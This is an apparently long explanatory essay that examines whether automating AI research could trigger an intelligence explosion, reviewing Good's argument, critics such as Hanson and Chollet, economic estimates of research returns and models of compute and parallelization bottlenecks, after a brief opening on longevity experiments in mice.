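The LEV Foundation, which de Grey set up in 2022, made a more ambitious attempt with 1,000 mice aged about 18 months. It combined rapamycin with telomerase gene therapy (which restores the protective ends of chromosomes), a drug to kill worn-out cells, and transplants of blood stem cells. Some groups received all four treatments and others three, one or none, so the foundation could see what each contributed. The goal was to extend life by twelve months. In 2025 de Grey described a gain of about four months, close to the three to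 five months that Harrison and colleagues had achieved with rapamycin alone. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different mice and measures, but it gives little sign that the four treatments together did much more than rapamycin alone.

None of these experiments reproduces the sequence in de Grey's argument. LEV requires researchers to develop better therapies after the first treatment and then rejuvenate the same patients again. In these experiments, the mice received their treatments together or within a short period, and all the treatments existed before the experiment began. No published study appears to have followed that sequence in any mammal. Researchers could test it in mice by giving a new treatment only to animals that an earlier one had kept alive beyond their normal lifespan.

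In people, later drugs have added to the benefits of earlier ones against particular diseases. In a trial that Peter Sever and colleagues reported in 2003, about 10,000 people already taking drugs for high blood pressure were also given a statin or a placebo. Those on the statin had 36% fewer heart attacks and deaths from coronary heart disease. They also had 13% fewer deaths from all causes, though that difference could be due to chance. If it was real and applied at every age, the statin lowered these patients' risk of death to that of similar patients about a year and a half younger.

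## The intelligence explosion argument and the objection from diminishing returns

In the argument for an intelligence explosion, each improved machine helps to design the next one, whereas patients who live longer do not speed up the search for the next therapy. The loop can still slow down, because each round of improvement may bring a smaller gain than the last.

### Good's argument, step by step

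Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes Alan Turing's prediction in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, described a mechanism for this in 1959. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, named it the "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument needs four premises:

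1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will do it better than any person.
3. People managed to design the first machine, so a better designer can produce a better one, which can improve on itself in the same way.
4. The gains do not shrink from round to round, and the rounds do not keep getting longer.

It follows that machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends chiefly on the fourth premise, which Good never states. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successors score 150, 175 and 187.5, with each gain half as large as the last. Every machine is better than its designer, as the third premise requires, but none reaches 200. If each machine were instead 50% better than the one before, the tenth successor would score almost 5,800.

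Good came closest to discussing the size of the gains when he answered the physicist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. This was a guess, and language models have not shown returns that large. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that doubling the computing power used in training lowered a model's prediction error by only about 3%, although small falls in error can bring new abilities.

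Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. But somebody would have to make and pay for that equipment, so this version of the loop also depends on outside inputs.

The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, opens its restatement of the argument with the growing list of tasks at which computers surpass people. This list supports the first premise but not the fourth, since machines could surpass people at everything while each further improvement was still smaller than the last.

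### Three attempts to fill the gap

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases roughly tenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the possible obstacles but doubted they would matter much. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but the difference in what they designed was enormous.

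That comparison shows that talent matters a great deal when people face the same problems, but not whether gains keep pace as the problems get harder. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad lists Good, Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among the hypothesis's defenders and argues that they have not given enough evidence for such a strong claim about growth.

Yudkowsky treated the question as an open empirical problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much extra thinking power a system gains by using the thinking power it has to improve itself, which he called the return on "cognitive reinvestment". If the return is large enough, each improvement enables a bigger one, much as the chain reaction in a Chicago pile grows when the multiplication factor is above 1.

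His main evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. Natural selection would have stopped favouring bigger brains if the extra tissue had brought little benefit, so returns cannot have collapsed over that range. However, early humans did not design their children's brains, so the fossil record can show that bigger brains were worth having but not how much harder they get to design.

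In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated the effort from the difficulty:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into a system, and recalcitrance is the amount of work each unit of improvement takes. While people do the designing, optimisation power depends on how many of them a company hires. Once the system does most of the designing, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls.

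Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance at the critical stage. For instance, a system that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries, and one missing insight might hold back a program that was otherwise nearly complete. These reasons support a jump more than a long acceleration, because a system can gain the knowledge in those libraries only once.

The most recent restatement of the argument is based on the number of researchers, which is easier to measure than intelligence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that once AI systems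 match experts at about today's running costs, one leading company's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because its feedback loop is fast. A company can use a better program almost at once but has to wait for a factory to produce a better chip. They list diminishing returns first among the frictions that might stop the loop, so the premise Good left out is still the one in dispute.

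### Hanson on improvement spread across an economy

Robin Hanson, who expected economic growth to jump again but not to become infinite, debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008. Hanson accepted that machines might transform the economy, but he doubted that one project could improve itself quickly enough to leave everyone else behind. In his view, most progress comes from many small innovations at different firms, which buy each other's tools and copy each other's ideas. A project that tried to make everything itself would lose more by cutting itself off than it gained from its own discoveries.

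He also distrusted the idea of intelligence as a single quantity. In a 2011 blog post he parodied the argument by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness", so that people who became better would also be better at becoming better. His point was that having one word for many separate abilities doesn't guarantee a single mechanism for improving them all. A program could become much better at writing code without becoming any better at choosing experiments.

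Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Google DeepMind system that taught itself the board game Go from the rules alone. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its design was fairly simple and didn't use components from a wide network of suppliers. AlphaGo Zero shows how far one system can get by itself, but it isn't an example of Good's loop, because it got better at Go and not at designing Go programs.

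The past year has weakened Hanson's picture of many specialised tools. A few companies now use general systems for coding, running experiments and evaluating results, and use new ones internally before anyone else can buy them. His claim that improvements spread has held up better. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones. However, if the leading company were progressing at ten times today's pace, a rival four months behind would lack more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace.

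Even if Hanson is right, AI progress could still sustain itself. The feedback loop would run through many firms, and the acceleration would appear across the whole industry. His objection is mainly relevant to who would control an explosion and how suddenly outsiders would notice it.

### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

*The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that self-improving AI could not cause an intelligence explosion. In Chollet's summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, intelligence is "situational", the environment is the present bottleneck, and most human intelligence lies in civilisation, outside the brain. Someone with Einstein's brain would not have discovered relativity in the Stone Age, and a machine with a better brain would likewise soon need better instruments, data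 and colleagues.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using tools and technology. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains. If techne matters most, a cleverer machine is only a small part of what produces the next machine.

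Some of Chollet's supporting arguments were weak. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed this as trivial because the theorem is about random problems, and Yudkowsky made the same objection in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Real problems have structure, and a method that exploits it can do well on nearly all the problems anyone cares about. Chollet also argued that people of extreme intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary results. Aaronson offered John von Neumann, Isaac Newton and Albert Einstein as counterexamples.

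The argument about surroundings is more serious, but it applies better to some cases than others. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn calculus, so brains can be the bottleneck too. The argument is also weaker when a company can run a million copies of one program, because the copies can divide up the work, read each other's notes and start from everything people have already written. Chollet compared a single improved mind with all of human society, while Chan and colleagues are considering something closer to a second society.

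For AI research itself, events in 2026 have weakened his objection considerably. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, and that AI agents can quickly test whether a change helped. Much of the environment that matters for this work is inside a data centre, but the bottleneck remains because the experiments need computing power. They also point out that in biology, feedback from the real world may stay slow and expensive.

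### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi took a more direct approach and checked the record. Sixty years after Good's article, he counted "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon. He wrote that no system had shown sustained self-improvement and that human teams had conceived every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. He also estimated that yearly research spending had risen from $52 billion to $250 billion in about five years, whereas he thought it should fall if AI were taking over its own development.

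Most of those sixty years are poor evidence, because until recently no machine could do AI research. Good's only prediction about that period was his guess at a date. One would also expect spending to rise whether or not an explosion is coming, since companies that expect large returns from automation will invest heavily to automate first.

Two of El Louadi's results follow largely from how he measured progress. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already close to 90%, and scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink. His chart of AI progress shows a straight line with no acceleration. He calculated that line by converting growth in computing power into lower error with a fixed formula, which would leave out any acceleration from better algorithms.

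His claim that people make all the advances was already too strong in 2025. That May, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a change that cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. By 2026 the claim was much harder to defend. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that systems working on their own solved one problem in AI safety research better than human experts did. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

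El Louadi is still right about the explosion itself. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady, and they accept that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion. The events of 2026 show that AI can do a growing share of the work in Good's loop. Older technologies provide more evidence on the separate question of whether the gains shrink from round to round.

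### Is science linear?

Chollet observed that science already improves itself, because scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments and computers. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he judged that the significance of their discoveries has grown only linearly. According to Mind Matters (2018), he concluded that intelligence will also keep increasing at a linear pace.

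But whether progress is linear depends on the unit of measurement. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, which is exponential growth in density but linear growth in the number of doublings. Thorstad argues against an explosion by noting that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. However, chess ratings are logarithmic, since every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten.

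In a feedback loop, improvements are best measured by how much they contribute to the next round of research. A chess program that gains 400 rating points is no better at writing chess programs, but a chip with twice as many transistors lets engineers run larger simulations of the next chip. Economists have measured how much research each doubling of transistor count took.

### Computer chips as a test

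In 1971, Intel engineers drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor, the 4004, by hand. It had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion, far more than any team could place by hand. Engineers use software to arrange the parts, connect them and check for errors, and that software runs on chips that earlier software helped to design. Since 2020, Google has used an AI system to lay out parts of its AI chips.

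The feedback loop therefore ran for decades, but chip density kept doubling at a regular pace, a pattern known as Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. If feedback alone were enough to produce a runaway, the doublings should have come faster and faster.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, worked out what keeping up that pace had required. They started from a simple identity:

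growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The estimated number of researchers is the total research spending of the main chip makers and equipment suppliers divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. This converts spending on laboratories and machines into an equivalent number of people. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end of that period this growth took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity had therefore halved roughly every ten years. With only as many researchers as in 1971, density in 2014 would have grown by about 2% a year.

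These figures already include the help engineers got from computers. Each generation of engineers had far better tools than the last, yet companies still needed many more of them. Better chips made chip design easier, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in almost every area they studied. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled from 1960, while research productivity for these crops fell by about 5% a year. In medicine, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one year in 2006. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth roughly halved, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41.

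According to Nintil, a blog that discusses the study critically, a follow-up applied the same method to China and Germany and found declines there too. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy considers the results alongside other research and reaches a similar view, qualified by the "mostly" in his title.

These findings are not clearly bad news. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft that put the increase at 25 times as many researchers, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense by then. The next doubling would add as many transistors per chip as all the earlier ones together. A 25-fold increase in research effort looks small beside that gain. Percentage growth is only one way to measure progress, and measured by transistors added, each researcher had become far more productive.

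### What if the researchers ran on the chips?

Defenders of the intelligence explosion reply that Moore's law didn't accelerate out of control because human researchers remained the scarce input. Computers took over more and more of the drawing, simulating and checking in chip design, but people still had to do the rest, and the industry could get more people only by hiring them. If software does half of the work instantly and people do the other half as before, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Automating 90% of the work makes the job ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. On this view, full automation would remove the limit set by human labor.

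Yudkowsky gave an early version of the reply in a 1996 essay. He asked what would happen if computer speed doubled every two years and the researchers themselves ran on the computers. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He left out the growing difficulty of research, which we can add using the chip figures.

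Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling raised the effort required for the next one by about 14%. Suppose machines do all the research and their number grows in proportion to chip density. After the first doubling, twice as many researchers work on a task that is 14% harder, so the second doubling takes 1.14 years instead of two. The third takes about eight months. The doublings keep getting shorter despite the rising difficulty, and an unlimited number of them fits into about 4.7 years.

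| | Effort needed for the next doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's example, constant difficulty | unchanged | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Difficulty rises as for chips | 14% more | 2 years | 1.1 years | 8 months |
| Difficulty rises as for the US economy | 8.6 times as much | 2 years | 8.6 years | 37 years |

The last row uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, where each 1% rise in productivity makes further growth take about 3.1% more research. Doubling the number of researchers is then far from enough to double productivity again, and progress nearly stops even though machines do all the research.

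In the growth equation, chip design with a fixed number of human researchers has an exponent p of about 0.8, so progress slows down. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to density, p becomes about 1.8, well above the returns threshold. The same history of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with either a slowdown or an explosion, depending on whether research is automated.

The calculation is much too simple to be a forecast for chips. Research spending paid for laboratories and test equipment as well as people, and extra machine researchers would not supply the laboratories or equipment. A new chip factory takes years to build, which sets a minimum length for each round. Researchers can also duplicate each other's work. If doubling their number raised their output by only 40%, and each doubling of density made the next one 14% harder, each doubling would still take less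 time than the one before, but the whole series would take about eleven years.

### From logic to measurement

Good's argument fails logically because machines can go on designing better machines while the gains shrink. The common objection, that ideas get harder to find, also fails. Bloom and colleagues show that they do, but an explosion requires only that the research workforce grow faster than the difficulty. In chip making, the difficulty rose slowly relative to the improvement in chips. For the same percentage improvement, it rose about 16 times as fast in the wider economy. We can't determine by philosophical argument whether AI research is more like chip making or the wider economy.

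Researchers therefore need to measure how much extra work each improvement in AI software requires and how much it adds to research capacity. The parameter r compares the two. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r for three branches of AI research, all on the side of the threshold where progress accelerates, though with substantial uncertainty. These estimates all come from a period when people did most of the research. A machine workforce might find different problems difficult, or run out of easy improvements sooner.

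The reply about scarce human researchers also assumes that nothing else becomes scarce in their place. Companies need chips to test new ideas, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the loop. Training runs can take three months or more, and the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Some tasks may also still require people. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such tasks, but they add that nobody has data on which tasks would still require people.

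AI companies have some of the missing figures. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide their research budgets among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running automated researchers. Without that breakdown, an outsider who sees faster progress can't tell whether it comes from automation or from higher spending.

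## Models of AI improving its own software

Economists have put Good's argument into a short equation whose outcome depends on whether one number, r, is above or below 1. Several teams have tried to estimate r from past research. Others have asked whether a shortage of chips, or tasks that AI still cannot do, would stop the feedback loop even if r is above 1.

### The equation

Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the research effort behind Moore's law, introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress across a whole economy. For AI software it becomes:

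dA/dt = c × E^L × A^(1 − B)

A is the level of the software, measured by how much research work it gets out of each chip. E is research effort, and c sets the overall pace. L determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If L is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 50% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. B determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If B is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, software that has become four times as good improves at half its former percentage rate.

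Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on those chips, so E rises in proportion to A. With a new value for c, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + L − B)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + L − B. Progress accelerates if L is larger than B, that is, if r = L/B is above 1. In the long run, r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

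With L at 0.6 and B at 0.5, r is 1.2. Doubling research effort then makes software about 2.3 times as good, which provides 2.3 times as many researchers. Each doubling of software takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, an unlimited number of doublings fits into about 15 months. With L at 0.4 and B unchanged, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

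The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about seven and a half months when r is 1.2 and fourteen months, less than twice as long, when it is 0.8. Software could therefore improve enormously below the threshold if automation made the first doublings fast. How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between L and B, so r alone doesn't determine it. If L were 0.3 and B 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but the infinite series of doublings would last 29 months instead of 15.

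### Estimating r

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate r from periods when people did the work. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with more elaborate ones and applies them to several kinds of software.

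Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many rating points each change adds, and the researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold is slightly more than one standard error away. Because each test uses computing power, this estimate partly measures the return on computers as well as on programmers' ideas.

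For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each field. Each estimate combines a single data point with loose prior assumptions. All four are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. The research organisation Epoch AI, where all three worked, published a summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which gives the chess result more weight than the others.

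The table also includes two later estimates. The one for training language models is from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and the one in the last row is from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | includes 1 | Publishing authors |
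| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Publishing authors |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 1.6 | includes 1 | Publishing authors |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | includes 1 | Publishing authors |
| Training language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Publishing authors |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff at AI companies |

Only the range for training language models lies wholly above 1. That estimate measures the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Tadepalli's estimate fits the equation better. It relies mainly on the fall in the computing power that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, supplemented by three estimates of training efficiency. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so r is barely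 above 1. If research effort had instead grown 3.2-fold a year, the top of Tadepalli's range, r would be 0.8.

Research effort is hard to count even when the records are good. To measure the effort behind a chess program, one could count the people working on the best few programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a new field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts smaller, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r.

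Effort and results also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to separate L from B. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the figures that Bloom and colleagues had used for the whole American economy. The number of researchers and productivity had moved so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as useful for telling L and B apart as three years of data would normally be. The data could not rule out an L of zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers raised productivity must have other reasons to believe it.

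This uncertainty affects forecasts of speed. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get an L of 1.40 and a B of 1.01. They calculate that software progress, which now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But an L above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r and an L of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

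In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson adjust the historical estimates of r for two omissions. The estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as giving models tools, and new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Eth and Davidson think including each of these could as much as double r, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They lower that range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because all the measured progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. These adjustments are judgements, and they change r by as much as most of the measured estimates differ from one another.

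### How fast and how far

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what might follow full automation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their starting point is AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much research labour, on a stock of chips that never grows. They ran the model many times with three main inputs drawn at random:

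| Input | Range | Median or main source |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | a million to ten thousand trillion times | Partly guesswork |

In about 60% of the runs, AI made more than three years of progress in less than a year, and in about 20% it made more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall pace, which Davidson and Houlden attribute half to software and half to growth in computing power. In three years, AI went from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first version of ChatGPT.

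The 60% figure depends heavily on the immediate speed-up. At the median speed-up of eight times, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. To fit ten years of overall progress into one, software progress has to average 20 times its old pace, so most runs that reach this need r to stay above 1 long enough to add to the initial speed-up.

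Evidence for the speed-up is limited. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall, and their answers ranged from twofold to twentyfold. Other researchers expected that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, which suggests that extra labour could still achieve a lot when chips are scarce.

In the simulation, r also falls by a fixed amount with every doubling, reaching zero when software can improve no further. If r starts at 1.2 and software can still improve ten-billion-fold, or about 33 doublings, r drops below 1 after five or six doublings. Each doubling after that takes longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden warn that this very specific rule could be too aggressive or too conservative, and they call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

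### Experiments need chips too

Automated researchers need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could soon have millions of researchers waiting to run experiments. How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, better planning can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, the supply of experiments limits progress however many researchers there are.

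In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that the usual condition for the loop, that r exceeds 1, still applies when the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, software could accelerate indefinitely only if improvements became easier to find as it advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers would then already be causing an explosion without AI.

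The estimate of the elasticity is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing power and researchers are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

The result reverses if research depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests they could not do without them. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers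 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate is particularly fragile. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, although that number is one of the two inputs they were trying to compare. The first estimate uses the same assumption but depends on it less.

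Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a middle value, an elasticity of exactly 1. At that value, a fixed supply of chips lowers r but doesn't cap progress. If labour and experiments each contribute half of research output, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7, which takes the loop from well above the threshold to below it.

Small experiments offer a way around this limit, since researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from much smaller ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, working at a thousandth of full size is a one-time gain. To escape the limit permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models.

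### Improvements that need bigger computers

Extrapolating from small experiments is harder if the best ideas look unimpressive in them. By one influential estimate, training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models one at a time. Together, the changes they tested made training only about eight times as efficient. Even when they included estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

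The largest missing part seems to come from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word after another. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the largest training runs of 2023 and got a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. Better choices about how much data to use for a model of a given size added a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could explain, measured in doublings.

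Past efficiency growth is an uncertain guide to a future in which computing power stops growing, because part of the measured software progress came from running the same algorithm on bigger computers, where its advantage was larger. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models of one design. The models seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Gains that depend on bigger computers would end if computing power stopped growing, so estimates of r that include them are too high.

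The fixed stock of computers in an intelligence explosion would still be enormous, however, so researchers could use any algorithm that works well at the present scale. They might also look for different kinds of algorithms than researchers have so far. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept growing.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which models had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Leading models have many thousands of times more. The study also stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length, and does not explain a 6.5-fold difference from the original estimate.

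### Tasks that AI cannot do

The basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks.

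Tadepalli calculates a separate r for efficiency and for capability, and shows that an explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same number of automated researchers over more and more tasks. Full automation isn't necessary, as long as the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

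For efficiency, r is 1.07, as in the table above. To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. After removing the part of the trend due to growth in computing power, he gets an r of 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

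When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. The share of simulations with an explosion ranged from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

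The capability estimate assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. An experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to decide which of ten ideas deserves a month of computing time, but a model with a horizon of many hours might still choose badly. METR's 96 tasks may also be a poor sample of the work AI companies do. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so his 49% covers only whether AI can replace researchers' thinking. His figure is close to Davidson and Houlden's, but it does not independently confirm theirs because both models use some of the same research into efficiency.

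### Too many researchers at once

An L below 1 accounts for some duplicated work, but it doesn't limit how fast a large enough workforce could make progress. With L at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. They would do a year's work in a little over two hours, which is less time than many single experiments take.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that at any given moment there is a limit to how fast technology can improve, however many researchers work on it. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. In AI research, many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow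 more runs side by side but don't remove this wait. The researchers must also avoid repeating each other's work and combine their results. Copies of one model have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

The ceiling can rise as researchers develop faster chips, better simulations and better ways to coordinate many AI agents. If it rises at least as fast as the automated workforce, the outcome still depends on the usual condition on r. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, though later. If it rises more slowly still, automation could make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 therefore still rules out a software explosion, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to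 guarantee one.

AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell thinks this could cause a large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, after which the limit on that number would again depend on further inventions. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, although he proposes a way to do so.

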